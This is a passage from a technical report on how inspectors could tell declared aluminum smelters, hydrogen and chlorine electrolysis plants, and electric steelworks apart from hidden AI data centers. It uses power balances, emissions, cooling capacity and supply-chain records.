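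The number of cells depends on the current. At 500,000 amperes and 94 percent efficiency, one cell makes about 3.8 tonnes of aluminum a day, so the smelter needs 227 cells. At 2.1 megawatts each, they use 477 of the smelter's 500 megawatts, and the other 23 go to rectifier losses, fans and the rest of the plant. Dividing the full 500 megawatts by 2.1 would therefore overcount the cells, at nearly 240. The operator would also install a few spares for when cells are being relined, so a total of 230 to 240 fits the declaration. If the cells were split between two potrooms and each took up six to seven meters of hall, each room would be 700 to 800 meters long before allowing for work areas.

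Records from the Tomago smelter, also in Australia, closely match this calculation. Tomago started in 1983 with two potlines of 240 cells each, running at 181,000 amperes, and could make 240,000 tonnes a year. The formula, again at 94 percent efficiency, gives the same figure. After a third potline brought the total to 760 cells at about 182,000 amperes, the plant's output was 385,000 tonnes, and the formula gives 382,000. An inspector who can count the live cells and read the current can therefore estimate production closely without weighing any metal. The cell count alone is a poor guide because the current differs between smelters. The 500-megawatt smelter would need about 630 cells like Tomago's original ones, instead of 227.

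Published figures are less dependable. Public sources list Portland as a 500-megawatt smelter with a capacity of 345,000 tonnes a year. These figures work out to 12.7 megawatt-hours per tonne, which would make a plant from the 1980s more efficient than the Chinese average for 2015. Most likely someone rounded the power figure, or the two figures come from different years. A checker should insist on metered electricity and weighed metal for the same months.

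Even then, electricity use per tonne varies enough between genuine smelters that it could hide a data center. At a plant of this size, a difference of one megawatt-hour per tonne amounts to 36 megawatts, enough for 31,000 to 36,000 H100-equivalents. The industry's own check allows even more variation. When the International Aluminium Institute collected its 2019 data, it queried answers that differed from the 2015 figures by about 15 percent, so a smelter that used a tenth of its power for computers would pass.

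Water use is weak evidence for telling a smelter from a data center. At the institute's average of 5.6 cubic meters per tonne of aluminum, the example smelter would consume about 4,800 cubic meters of fresh water a day. A 500-megawatt data center cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 18,000. However, many data centers use dry cooling, and the institute warns that smelters measure their water use in different ways.

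### What the cells give off

Carbon dioxide is by far the largest emission. Process emissions from electrolysis in 2021 were 1.5 tonnes per tonne of aluminum, according to a conference keynote published by TMS (2023), a society of metals engineers. The 500-megawatt smelter would therefore release about 470,000 tonnes a year from its anodes. At the concentrations the Joint Research Centre reports, its fans have to move 550 to 830 cubic meters of gas per second, which is why the ducts and filter houses are so large.

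A coal-fired power station that supplied the smelter would emit around 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than eight times as much as the anodes. Coal provided 80 percent of the electricity for Chinese smelters in 2019, according to the International Aluminium Institute, often from stations beside them. Most of the carbon dioxide measured at such a site comes from the power station, which would run the same way if the electricity went to computers.

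Sulfur dioxide beside a coal-fired station also doesn't show that the potrooms are running, because burning coal produces it too. In a smelter, it comes from sulfur in the petroleum coke, typically about 2 percent of the anode. Cells that emit 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal burn about 410 kilograms of carbon, which at 2 percent sulfur produces 16 kilograms of sulfur dioxide. The example smelter would emit about 5,000 tonnes a year without a wet scrubber, since fresh alumina traps little of the gas.

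Hydrogen fluoride is more specific to smelting. It forms in the bath, and any that escapes the hoods leaves through the roof. Total fluoride emissions, including dust, ranged from about 4 kilograms per tonne of aluminum in older designs of the 1970s to half a kilogram in the best plants of 2007. The example smelter would therefore emit between 160 and 1,250 tonnes a year. Coal burning, brickworks and phosphate plants can also release fluoride, because some coal and the raw materials of those plants contain fluorine, but a data center has no process that releases it.

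The two gases from anode effects are the perfluorocarbons CF4 and C2F6. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, estimates that CF4 lasts 50,000 years in the atmosphere and C2F6 lasts 10,000. Both are very powerful greenhouse gases. The International Aluminium Institute's *Perfluorocarbon (PFC) Emissions* now counts a tonne of CF4 as 7,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of C2F6 as 12,400.

TMS puts perfluorocarbon emissions in 2021 at 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of aluminum. If all of it were CF4, the 500-megawatt smelter would release about 35 tonnes a year, or roughly 100 kilograms a day. Emissions vary widely between plants, because good control of the alumina feed prevents most anode effects. Measurements on modern cells showed that they also release perfluorocarbons at normal voltage, with no anode effect that the control system would register. Before that,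 it seemed that the best modern smelters might emit almost nothing. Adding the normal-voltage emissions to its inventory was the main reason that the International Aluminium Institute's CF4 figure rose by 41 percent.

That helps verification because it makes a large smelter that emits no CF4 less plausible. Setting a minimum would be unwise, though, because the institute's assumptions about China rest on measurements at a sample of smelters between 2008 and 2013, and the country has built many cells since then.

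### Measuring the gases from outside

The TROPOMI instrument on the European Sentinel-5P satellite measures sulfur dioxide worldwide from the ultraviolet sunlight the gas absorbs. Each pixel covers about 5.5 by 3.5 kilometers, but by averaging many passes, analysts can pick out individual power stations and copper smelters. The weakest sources found this way emit roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, about twice as much as the example smelter. A very large aluminum smelter with no scrubber might show up, but if it had its own coal-fired power station, analysts could not separate the emissions of the two.

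The prospects for detecting a smelter's carbon dioxide by satellite are worse. Satellites have measured plumes from big power stations, but these emit many times as much carbon dioxide as a potline does, and the air already contains a lot of the gas. The hydrogen fluoride that satellites measure is mostly high in the stratosphere, where it forms as old refrigerants break down, and is unrelated to any particular smelter.

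Scientists measure CF4 and C2F6 from a distance with a few monitoring stations, including one on the South Korean island of Jeju, that sample the air several times a day and analyze it with a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. Researchers then run weather models backward to estimate where the gases came from. This works for countries and large regions, though the error on a national total is several percent at best. It can't single out an ordinary smelter. The example smelter makes only about 0.7 percent of China's aluminum and probably emits a similar share of the country's CF4 and C2F6, which is less than the error. Chip factories and rare-earth smelters also release CF4.

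Closer to the plant, however, the CF4 should be easy to detect. A rough dispersion calculation suggests that emissions of 35 tonnes a year, in a steady wind of five meters a second, would add several hundred parts per trillion to the air five kilometers downwind, where the background level is only about 90. An inspector could fill a few steel flasks on a public road, upwind and downwind of the plant, and send them to a laboratory that can detect differences of less than one part per trillion. A neighboring aluminum plant or chip factory could confuse the result, but a data center or coal-fired power station could not. Anode effects are intermittent, so the inspector should take samples over several days before drawing conclusions from a low value.

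The other gases are also easier to measure nearby. Inspectors can drive an ultraviolet spectrometer under the plume and multiply the sulfur dioxide overhead by the wind speed to get the emission rate. The error is typically 20 to 30 percent, mostly because the wind speed is uncertain. Smelters monitor hydrogen fluoride with a laser that shines along the potroom roof, and inspectors could set up a similar beam along the downwind fence. A slower method is to sample leaves and grass around the plant. They take up fluoride from the air, so new growth reflects the current season's emissions.

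The potline's magnetic field might also be detectable. Half a million amperes flow down one potroom and back through another, which makes the pair a large electromagnet. With halls 800 meters long and 60 meters apart, the field three kilometers away would be roughly 90 nanotesla. The Earth's field is about 50,000 nanotesla, but an ordinary survey magnetometer can resolve a difference of one nanotesla. No computer hall contains such a current loop. The 90-nanotesla figure is only a calculation, and smelters often have extra conductors that alter the field. Local rocks can also produce differences this large, so an analyst would have to look for a change in the field when the declared load rose or fell.

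So it can be hard to confirm an individual smelter by its gases from space, but fairly easy from a few kilometers away. This favors an agreement that lets inspectors sample the air near declared plants, which is much less intrusive than letting them inside.

### What remains when a smelter stops

When a smelter stops production, its appearance from above barely changes. The potrooms, silos, stacks, ducts, substation and rectifiers remain, and old fluoride stays in the soil. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) lists two American smelters as temporarily shut down, Hawesville in Kentucky since 2022 and New Madrid in Missouri since 2024. Someone with a single photograph of either could easily mistake it for a working plant. The power connection also remains valuable, which is one reason companies have bought closed smelters for data centers.

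A checker should give little weight to any of these remains. Shipments in and out are better evidence, provided that the quantities agree. Each year, the example smelter should ship well over half a billion dollars' worth of aluminum to customers who have their own records of the purchase. Deliveries of alumina and carbon should match that output, because if metal leaves the site but no alumina arrives, the metal was made elsewhere.

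Used anode butts and spent lining are harder to explain without electrolysis. The butts come out of the cells every day with frozen bath stuck to them. The lining absorbs fluoride and forms cyanide over years of use. Most countries treat it as hazardous waste, which requires permits and disposal records. If a lining lasts about five years, the example plant has to dig out and replace the lining of around 45 cells a year, nearly one a week. After ten years it should be able to document several hundred relinings and some 80,000 to 110,000 tonnes of waste.

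A state might explain the absence of anode deliveries and carbon dioxide by saying that its smelter uses inert anodes, which do not burn and which release oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. The Joint Research Centre knows of pilots by the Russian company Rusal and by Elysis, a venture of Alcoa and Rio Tinto, but rates the technology at 4 to 5 on a nine-point scale of readiness. A 500-megawatt plant would require a far more mature technology. It would also need as much alumina as a conventional smelter and would still have to ship the metal.

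A smelter that started up two years ago may have relined only a handful of cells, so a short waste record is no cause for suspicion. At a plant that new, the checker has to rely on the alumina, the anodes and the air downwind.

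## What hydrogen and chlorine electrolysis plants consume and give off

A hydrogen plant leaves fewer traces than a smelter. It takes in water and electricity and makes two colorless gases, so inspectors have no alumina trains, anodes or spent lining to count. A modern plant also consists largely of plain halls beside a big substation, as do many data centers. Chlorine plants use similar equipment but are easier to verify because they need so much salt.

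### How water electrolysis works

An electrolyzer passes direct current through water and splits it:

2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂

An alkaline electrolyzer has metal electrodes in a solution of potassium hydroxide, with a porous sheet between them. Hydrogen bubbles off the negative electrode and oxygen off the positive one, and the sheet keeps the gases apart. A proton-exchange-membrane (PEM) electrolyzer replaces the liquid with a thin polymer film that hydrogen ions can cross. It needs very pure water and some iridium, a scarce metal.

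Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes 26,600 ampere-hours of charge, so the electricity use of a cell follows the same kind of formula as for aluminum:

electricity in kWh per kg = 26.6 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency

*A One-GigaWatt Green-Hydrogen Plant* (van ’t Noordende and Ripson, 2022) presents a design for a Dutch port. The alkaline version runs at 1.8 volts and 98 percent current efficiency, so its cells use about 49 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. Transformers, rectifiers, pumps and compressors raise the total to about 52. Roughly 39 of the 52 leave the site as chemical energy in the hydrogen, which is important for telling such a plant from a data center.

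Plants with today's equipment seem to need more electricity. Sinopec's plant at Kuqa has 52 electrolyzers that each make 1,000 cubic meters of hydrogen an hour, according to S&P Global (2023). The plant is rated at 260 megawatts, which works out to 56 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. The planned figures for another Chinese plant, at Narisong in Inner Mongolia, work out to 59.

### The plant around the cells

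Each cell needs less than two volts, so manufacturers press hundreds together into a stack. In the Dutch design, an alkaline stack has 335 cells, is about six meters long and draws 20 megawatts. A rectifier feeds two stacks in series at 1,200 volts.

Power reaches the site at 380 kilovolts, and the high-voltage transformers and switchgear take up about a fifth of its ten hectares. The stacks stand in two buildings, each roughly 100 meters long. Between the buildings are the separators, vessels in which the gas comes out of the liquid before the liquid returns to the stacks. The hydrogen passes through a unit that removes the last traces of oxygen and then through dryers, and compressors raise its pressure from 5 to 30 bar. The plant releases the oxygen into the air. Cooling towers and a water-treatment building stand at the edge of the site.

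Van ’t Noordende and Ripson designed this plant for 2030, using stacks that were not yet on the market when they wrote. Their earlier version, which uses equipment available in 2020, has 432 alkaline stacks instead of 48, covers 17 hectares and keeps the separators indoors. Kuqa, with its five-megawatt machines, is probably closer to the earlier version. An analyst who sees no separators outside a declared hydrogen plant therefore can't conclude that it has none.

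### A declared 500-megawatt hydrogen plant

The table is for a plant that draws 500 megawatts around the clock and uses 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. The heat figures are half those for the one-gigawatt design. They cover both types of electrolyzer, with new stacks at the low end and worn ones at the high end.

| | Per kg of hydrogen | Per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 52 kWh | 500 MWh | 12,000 MWh |
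| Hydrogen out | 1 kg | 9.6 t | 231 t |
| Oxygen out | 7.9 kg | 76 t | 1,830 t |
| Water split | 8.9 kg | 86 t | 2,060 t |
| Heat to remove | 9–16 kWh | 90–150 MWh | 2,100–3,600 MWh |

The oxygen is nearly useless as evidence, because air is already 21 percent oxygen and the plume soon mixes in. Hydrogen is more promising, because the air contains only about half a part per million of it and some always escapes through vents, seals and purges. If 1 percent of the output escaped, the dispersion calculation used for a smelter's CF4 would give an increase of several hundred parts per billion five kilometers downwind, about doubling the background. Even a tenth of that leak should show up in a flask sample, although hydrogen from a refinery next door would make the result hard to interpret.

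Hydrogen is bulky to store, so a plant of this size has to move it out quickly. A high-pressure truck trailer carries about a tonne at most, and moving a day's output by road would take more than 230 of them. The plant therefore needs a pipeline to a customer, usually a short one because long hydrogen pipelines are rare. China has only about 400 kilometers of hydrogen pipeline in operation, compared with 128,000 kilometers of long-distance gas pipeline, according to Patel and Teo (2026), in *Q&A*.

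### What the customer's plant would show

World demand for hydrogen passed 100 million tonnes in 2025, nearly all of it from industry and refining, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*. In China, about half goes into ammonia and methanol, and another quarter into oil refining and making chemicals from coal. Any one plant is therefore likely to have few possible customers nearby.

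An ammonia plant could turn 231 tonnes of hydrogen into 1,300 tonnes of ammonia a day. It would need a unit to separate nitrogen from air, large compressors, a hot high-pressure reactor and refrigerated tanks. The ammonia would fill about 43 trucks a day, or a 25,000-tonne ship every 19 days. The ammonia plant would therefore add traffic that the hydrogen plant lacks, along with buyers who keep their own records.

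A refinery is harder to check because it already uses hydrogen, which it typically makes from natural gas. If it started taking 231 tonnes a day by pipeline, it should make less of its own and buy roughly 750 tonnes less natural gas a day. A checker could look for that drop in the gas supplier's accounts, but it might not show if the refinery had expanded at the same time. A steelworks could use the same amount of hydrogen to turn ore into about 4,000 tonnes of iron a day.

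Such declarations agree to within 3 percent for NEOM, a Saudi project that will export its hydrogen as ammonia. The project plans to produce up to 600 tonnes of hydrogen a day. The Ammonia Energy Association's *NEOM ammonia marketing and distribution agreement finalised* (2026) gives up to 1.2 million tonnes of ammonia a year, which contains about 584 tonnes of hydrogen a day. Both figures are plans, which are easy to make consistent, so shipping records will be better evidence once the plant is running.

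### Chlorine

Chlorine plants split salt water, or brine:

2 NaCl + 2 H₂O → Cl₂ + H₂ + 2 NaOH

Chlorine forms at the positive electrode. Sodium crosses a membrane to the negative electrode, where water splits into hydrogen and hydroxide. The sodium and hydroxide form caustic soda (NaOH). A cell runs at about three volts. The plant also has rectifiers, brine purification equipment, chlorine dryers and compressors, and evaporators that concentrate the caustic soda.

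A 500-megawatt plant using 2.5 megawatt-hours per tonne of chlorine would make 4,800 tonnes of it a day, along with 5,400 tonnes of caustic soda and 136 tonnes of hydrogen. It would need about 7,900 tonnes of salt a day, nearly five times the weight of the alumina that a smelter of the same power needs. The salt would fill more than 260 trucks a day unless it came as brine through a pipe from a salt deposit. Chlorine is poisonous and hard to ship safely in these quantities, so most of it would go to a neighboring factory, often one that makes PVC plastic. The caustic soda usually leaves as a solution that is half water, which would come to about 10,800 tonnes a day.

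Ordinary large chlorine plants make a few hundred thousand tonnes a year and draw 50 to 150 megawatts on average. The plant most likely to reach 500 megawatts is Olin's at Freeport, Texas, which has had capacity for well over two million tonnes a year. Running at that capacity would take more than 550 megawatts, spread over several cell plants within a vast chemical complex. If a state declared a new chlorine plant of 100 megawatts, its size would be ordinary, but a 500-megawatt plant would be one of the largest in the world, and the salt it used and the caustic soda it made would be very hard to miss.

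### The largest hydrogen plants

Water electrolysis is still a small industry. The IEA put global capacity at just over 4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is less than the smelter in Patel's example draws. Another 2.5 gigawatts were under construction for 2026.

The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2025* (2025) reports that a 500-megawatt project started up in China in 2025. This is most likely the ammonia plant that Envision, a Chinese energy company, opened that July in Chifeng, Inner Mongolia. NEOM is more than four times as large. It had begun commissioning by August 2026 and expects to have a product to sell in 2027, according to pv magazine's *The hydrogen stream* (2026).

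The table adds Kuqa. The hours are calculated by dividing planned output by what the electrolyzers would make in an hour at full power.

| Plant | Rated power (MW) | Planned hydrogen (tonnes a year) | Full-power hours a year under the plan | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEOM, Saudi Arabia | 2,200 | 219,000 | 5,200 | Still commissioning in August 2026 |
| Chifeng, China | about 500 | 57,000 (as 320,000 t of ammonia) | 5,900 | First delivery to South Korea in March 2026 |
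| Kuqa, China | 260 | 20,000 | 4,300 | 2,010 t in the second half of 2023; a rate of about 10,000 t a year in 2024 |

None of the three is intended to run at full power for much more than two-thirds of the year. The Dutch design assumes 4,000 hours a year because its operation depends on the wind over the North Sea.

Kuqa's record also shows that "utilization" can mean different things. Wood Mackenzie's *Hydrogen case study* puts the plant's 2023 output at about 20 percent of rated capacity, measured against the 20,000-tonne target. That output was only about 10 percent of what 52 electrolyzers could have made by running nonstop from the end of June to late December. In Bloomberg's *Sinopec says massive green hydrogen plant has boosted run rates* (2024), the company's chairman puts utilization at 50 percent. He also said that the plant only needed a refinery upgrade to be finished to reach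 full capacity, so he presumably meant half the target, or about 2,100 hours a year at full power. Checkers should ask for tonnes and megawatt-hours instead of accepting a percentage.

There are few plants to check now, but their number could grow quickly. China has built capacity for more than 250,000 tonnes of renewable hydrogen a year and has more than 900,000 tonnes under construction, according to Deshun Liu of the country's National Energy Administration.

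### Why low output can be honest

Much of the shortfall comes from the power supply. A plant that runs on wind and solar power has to cut production when they drop, but it can't safely go below a minimum load. At low power the electrolyzer makes less oxygen, but hydrogen keeps leaking across the sheet between the electrodes, so its share of the gas on the oxygen side rises. In the Dutch design, that share is 0.3 percent at full load and 1.6 percent at the minimum load of 15 percent. The mixture can explode at around 4 percent hydrogen. Kuqa had to cut production for safety when its renewable supply fell below a threshold (S&P Global, 2024).

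A plant's customers can also be behind schedule. Kuqa's hydrogen goes to Sinopec's Tahe refinery, and the plant could not sell its full output until the refinery had expanded. Sinopec first expected to reach 20,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2025, but by February 2025 the expected date was 2026, according to 碳索氢能网's *中石化库车绿氢项目* (2025), a Chinese trade report.

A test that compares output with rated capacity would therefore flag honest plants. A threshold low enough to clear Kuqa in 2023 would also clear a plant that sent nine-tenths of its electricity to computers. Low output at an electrolysis plant can have several ordinary explanations. Aluminum smelters differ because they can't idle their cells from day to day, so months of low output from a fully powered smelter need a special explanation.

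However, idle electrolyzers use almost no electricity. Suppose a 500-megawatt plant reports making 92 tonnes of hydrogen a day, or 40 percent of its maximum, which takes about 200 megawatts on average. If the meter shows 200 megawatts, the plant is merely underused, but if it shows 450, then 250 megawatts are unexplained, enough to run 215,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents of recent Nvidia hardware.

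Even without a meter, the plant's equipment can limit how much power its hydrogen production could account for. The pipeline from Kuqa to the refinery carries 28,000 cubic meters an hour, a little over half of what the electrolyzers make at full power, and the storage tanks hold about four hours' production. Over a week or more, the hydrogen the plant delivers can therefore account for an average of no more than about 140 megawatts. If its power lines carried 260 megawatts day and night, slow hydrogen sales would not explain the other 120 megawatts or so.

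The power supply can set a similar limit. Chifeng has no grid connection and relies on 1.43 gigawatts of wind and solar with 680 megawatt-hours of storage, according to Notebookcheck. The storage would run a 500-megawatt load for less than an hour and a half. Electrolyzers can run on power that varies with the weather, but a data center that needed steady power could not. If a declared hydrogen plant has a large grid connection and draws the same power at midnight as at noon, an analyst should ask why. There may be an innocent reason, since a hydrogen plant on hydropower can also run steadily.

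### Electrolyzer halls and data halls

Like large AI data centers, electrolysis plants have large transformers, repeated electrical units with their own small coolers, and long modern halls with few openings. Neither needs much freight. Electrolyzer stacks run at only 70 to 100°C, so a thermal image shows nothing as hot as a furnace or the roof vents of a potroom. The magnetic test that might identify a potline probably wouldn't identify an electrolysis plant, because each pair of stacks has its own short loop carrying about 33,000 amperes instead of sharing one enormous loop.

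The amount of cooling is the best general way to tell these plants from a data center. A data center turns practically all its electricity into heat, so one that draws 500 megawatts has to remove 500 megawatts of heat. A hydrogen plant of the same size has to remove only 90 to 150 megawatts, because about three-quarters of the energy leaves in the gas. If a declared 500-megawatt hydrogen plant has cooling for the full 500, it is probably being used for something else. The type of cooling may also differ. Water from a hot electrolyzer stack can shed its heat in a simple cooling tower or dry cooler, but chips need cooler water, which many data centers get from rows of chillers.

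Water use also helps distinguish a hydrogen plant from a data center, though less reliably. With evaporative cooling, a 500-megawatt hydrogen plant would need about 6,000 to 8,000 cubic meters a day, including the water it purifies for the stacks, which is less than half as much as a data center would need. But a data center with dry coolers might need almost none. Very low water use would be stronger evidence of a data center, because a hydrogen plant must split more than 2,000 tonnes of water a day to make 231 tonnes of hydrogen.

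The gas equipment should be enough to identify most cases of full substitution, because a data center does not need dryers, hydrogen compressors, tall vents or a pipeline to an ammonia plant. Some of this equipment may be indoors or underground, but the customer's end of the pipeline is much harder to overlook. A customer that uses no hydrogen is as good a sign of substitution as a missing compressor.

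A mixed site has all that equipment in working order, so a data center there is harder to detect. Operators size the coolers for worn stacks, so a new 500-megawatt plant legitimately has about 45 to 50 megawatts of spare cooling. Electricity use per kilogram of hydrogen is no more precise a check. If a 500-megawatt plant needs 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram but reports 59, the figure implied for Narisong, the difference is about 59 megawatts, enough for 50,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents. To narrow that gap, a checker would need the voltage and current of each stack, which most operators record anyway because rising voltage shows that a stack is wearing out.

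## What electric steelworks consume and give off

A steelworks that melts scrap draws power in bursts. Its electric arc furnace may take more than 100 megawatts for half an hour and then almost nothing while the crew empties and refills it. The peak is therefore a poor guide to the plant's annual electricity use. An analyst who judges by the size of the furnace transformer will greatly overestimate the steady load that steelmaking can explain.

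### One batch

The furnace is a steel bowl lined with heat-resistant brick. In the usual design, three graphite electrodes hang through a removable roof, and electric arcs between them and the scrap melt the metal. A modern furnace normally takes less than 60 minutes from emptying one batch to emptying the next, according to IspatGuru, a reference site on steelmaking. A few decades ago, more than three hours was common.

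A batch begins with charging, when the roof swings aside and a crane drops in a bucket of scrap. The electrodes come down and melting starts. Many furnaces stop partway for a second bucket, because loose scrap takes up far more room than liquid steel. Once the metal is liquid, oxygen burns off unwanted carbon and other impurities. Lime helps trap some of the impurities in slag, a molten layer that floats on the steel. The crew removes the slag and then taps the furnace, letting the steel run into a ladle.

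The table shows how power might vary in a 150-tonne furnace that uses 0.4 megawatt-hours per tonne. The times are typical, not measurements from a particular mill.

| Stage | Minutes | Furnace power (MW) | Electricity (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Melting | 32 | 102 | 54 |
| Refining and removing slag | 6 | 56 | 6 |
| Tapping | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for the next batch | 3 | 0 | 0 |
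| Whole batch | 50 | 72 on average | 60 |

If this furnace works 7,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, it makes 1.26 million tonnes of steel and averages 58 megawatts over the year, a little over half its power during melting. Some mills shorten the pauses between melts. *One bucket charging Fast Arc™ in Jacksonville* describes a furnace in Florida that takes all its scrap in one bucket and keeps back 20 tonnes of liquid steel to help melt the next load. The designers expected it to tap 86 tonnes every 44.5 minutes, or about 116 tonnes an hour. At 0.4 megawatt-hours per tonne, it would average 46 megawatts while operating.

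A checker needs meter readings every minute or so to see single batches, because hourly readings merge them. The arc also fluctuates as the scrap shifts and collapses, which makes the voltage on nearby lines flicker. Utilities often monitor this flicker because other customers complain, so their records may help show that a furnace is running. Mills install equipment to reduce it, though, so a steady voltage doesn't prove the furnace is idle.

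### Peak power and annual output

IspatGuru puts the theoretical energy needed to melt a tonne of scrap at 0.35 to 0.37 megawatt-hours. A furnace can use only slightly more electricity than that, such as 0.4 megawatt-hours, despite losing a good deal of heat, because burning gas, coal and the carbon in the charge makes up for much of the loss. Operators can use less electricity by adding more fuel and oxygen, so two mills with no hidden data center may differ by 0.1 megawatt-hours per tonne or more. At the 1.26-million-tonne works, that difference would be 14 megawatts, enough for 12,000 to 14,000 H100-equivalents.

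The ladle furnace that adjusts the steel's composition, the dust fans, the caster and the rolling mill add roughly another 0.1 megawatt-hours per tonne. A 500-megawatt load could melt about 11 million tonnes a year if it all went to the melting furnaces, compared with the estimate of about 9 million given earlier for a whole works.

Real mills are much smaller than that, even those with very powerful furnaces. In the 1990s CMP, a research center supported by American electric utilities, wrote that furnace transformers could reach 150 megavolt-amperes. MMK Metalurji in Iskenderun, Turkey, has a transformer rated at 300 megavolt-amperes, which probably allows about 240 megawatts of real power. The works can make about 2.3 million tonnes of steel a year. At 0.4 megawatt-hours per tonne, its furnace would average 105 megawatts at full output, less than half its peak.

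Mobarakeh in Iran comes closest to being an exception. It can make about 7 million tonnes of steel a year in arc furnaces. It mostly melts iron made from ore using natural gas, and melting this iron takes more electricity than melting scrap. At 0.6 megawatt-hours per tonne, it would draw about 480 megawatts on average. A steelworks of this size is one of the largest industrial sites in its country, so analysts would very likely already know about it.

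### Scrap, slag and dust

Scrap usually arrives by rail, truck or barge and lies in an open yard, where cranes with magnets sort it and load it into buckets. The furnace stands in a tall hall with ducts running from its roof to large filter houses, which catch the dust. Slag cools in pits or an open yard. The liquid steel goes to a caster, which turns it into slabs or bars, and most works then roll these into plate, coil, rod or beams. Many works also have an oxygen plant.

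The daily figures are for the works that makes 1.26 million tonnes a year.

| | Per tonne of steel | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Steel out | 1 t | 3,450 t |
| Scrap in | 1.05–1.2 t | 3,600–4,100 t |
| Lime in | 25–140 kg | 90–480 t |
| Graphite electrodes used | 1–3 kg | 3–10 t |
| Slag out | 60–270 kg | 210–930 t |
| Filter dust out | 10–30 kg | 35–100 t |

This works would average only about 70 megawatts, but its scrap would weigh more than twice as much as the alumina the 500-megawatt smelter takes in. The scrap would fill 60 to 70 railway wagons a day. A scrap-based works that averaged 500 megawatts would need about 440 wagons a day, or eight trains of 55. It would also have to buy 10 million tonnes of scrap a year, and traders would notice a new buyer of that size. Gullström (2026) reports in *Brist på metallskrot hotar Sveriges gröna stålrevolution* that scrap is already short in Europe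 because steelmakers across the continent plan to use more of it.

Scrap and steel are the easiest flows to count from outside the site, and scrap sellers and steel customers keep their own records. Electrode deliveries are too small to notice in traffic, but only a limited number of companies make the large sizes, so their sales records are useful. Slag often goes to road builders. The dust contains zinc from galvanized scrap, and sometimes lead, so many countries treat it as hazardous waste and require a record of each shipment. Much of it goes to zinc recovery plants, which should be able to confirm what they received.

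Permits are another way to check whether a steelworks is real. The European Commission's *BAT conclusions for iron and steel production* (2012), which set environmental standards, apply to any works that can make more than 2.5 tonnes of steel an hour. The Jacksonville furnace makes more than forty times that. Air samples are less helpful than at a smelter, because the European Environment Agency considers arc furnaces an unlikely source of perfluorocarbons such as CF4. A lack of CF4 downwind is therefore not evidence against a working furnace.

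### Why coal-based steelworks explain so little

A steelworks that makes its iron in blast furnaces is a poor explanation for a large grid load, even if it produces 5 or 10 million tonnes a year. Coke and coal provide the heat and remove the oxygen from the ore. The liquid iron then goes to a converter, where a blast of oxygen burns off carbon and other impurities. According to NPTEL's *Module 2*, from an Indian engineering course, this releases enough heat to run the process without electricity, even with 20 to 30 percent scrap in the mix. Blowers and rolling mills need power, but large works usually burn gases from the coke ovens and furnaces in an on-site power station that covers much of the demand. A checker should meter that station too, because its output may never cross the grid connection.

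When a coal-based steelworks switches to arc furnaces, it draws much more power from the grid, and the grid company has to strengthen the supply. In September 2026, the Swedish company Vattenfall Eldistribution took delivery of two 392-tonne transformers for this purpose at SSAB's steelworks in Oxelösund, according to Evertiq's *Två 392-tonstransformatorer ska möjliggöra SSAB:s elektrifiering i Oxelösund* (2026). Equipment of this size has to be ordered years ahead and moved by special convoy.

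### Iron made with hydrogen

Steelworks can explain hundreds of megawatts if they make iron with hydrogen from electrolysis. The hydrogen takes the oxygen out of the ore and leaves water:

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

Reducing iron ore with hydrogen takes 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron in theory, and perhaps 58 in a real plant. At 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making the hydrogen takes about 3 megawatt-hours. Melting and rolling bring the total to roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours per tonne of steel, seven times as much as for steel made from scrap. A steelworks drawing 500 megawatts would therefore produce about 1.25 million tonnes a year, which is an ordinary size.

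Shipments of iron or steel alone can't show how much electricity a plant should need, because the same kind of shaft furnace can run on hydrogen or natural gas. With gas, the iron takes only about 0.1 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Producing two million tonnes a year would therefore account for about 700 megawatts if the plant used hydrogen, but less than 25 if it used gas. The choice of fuel can also change after a plant is announced. *Miljardsmäll för grönt stål* (Colliander, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Thyssenkrupp was renegotiating public funding for its new plant in Duisburg, because the green hydrogen the funding required was too expensive and hard to obtain. A checker should ask for the gas supplier's records as well as the steel tonnage.

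### Stegra's plant at Boden

The largest project of this kind in Europe is in Boden, in northern Sweden. Its owner, Stegra, formerly H2 Green Steel, plans to make more than 100,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year and use it on site. The company chose alkaline electrolyzers because it wanted more than 700 megawatts around the clock. Each 20-megawatt module is 40 meters long and nine meters high, and the modules fill four buildings on a 70-hectare site. Stegra later installed all 37, for a total of 740 megawatts, but still had to finish and test the hydrogen plant.

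These plans are consistent with each other. The iron plant is designed to produce 2.1 million tonnes a year. At 58 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron, it would need 122,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year, and making that hydrogen would take an average of 723 megawatts. Scrap would make up the rest of the 2.5 million tonnes of steel planned for the first phase. The furnaces and rolling mills would need about another 140 megawatts, for a total of about 870 megawatts.

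The power lines match that estimate. Vattenfall Eldistribution's *Miljökonsekvensbeskrivning* (2023), an environmental impact assessment, describes four 150-kilovolt lines from a new substation on the 400-kilovolt national grid. At 1,000 amperes each, they would together carry about 1,040 megawatts. The assessment names the steel company as the customer and gives the tower heights and the width of the strip to be cleared through the forest. A document like this would have helped Reeves with the Urals.

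Stegra's plant is well behind schedule. In 2025 the company expected to start making steel from scrap in 2026, begin using hydrogen soon afterward and reach steady operation by 2028. In April 2026 it announced that construction had slowed for several months while it raised money and that the timetable was under review. It completed a €1.4 billion financing round in June. By the end of September its board had found that finishing the plant would cost much more than it had assumed in June. The owners blamed inflation and the cost of speeding work up again, according to Haas (2026), in *Stegra seeks additional capital, appoints new ceo*.

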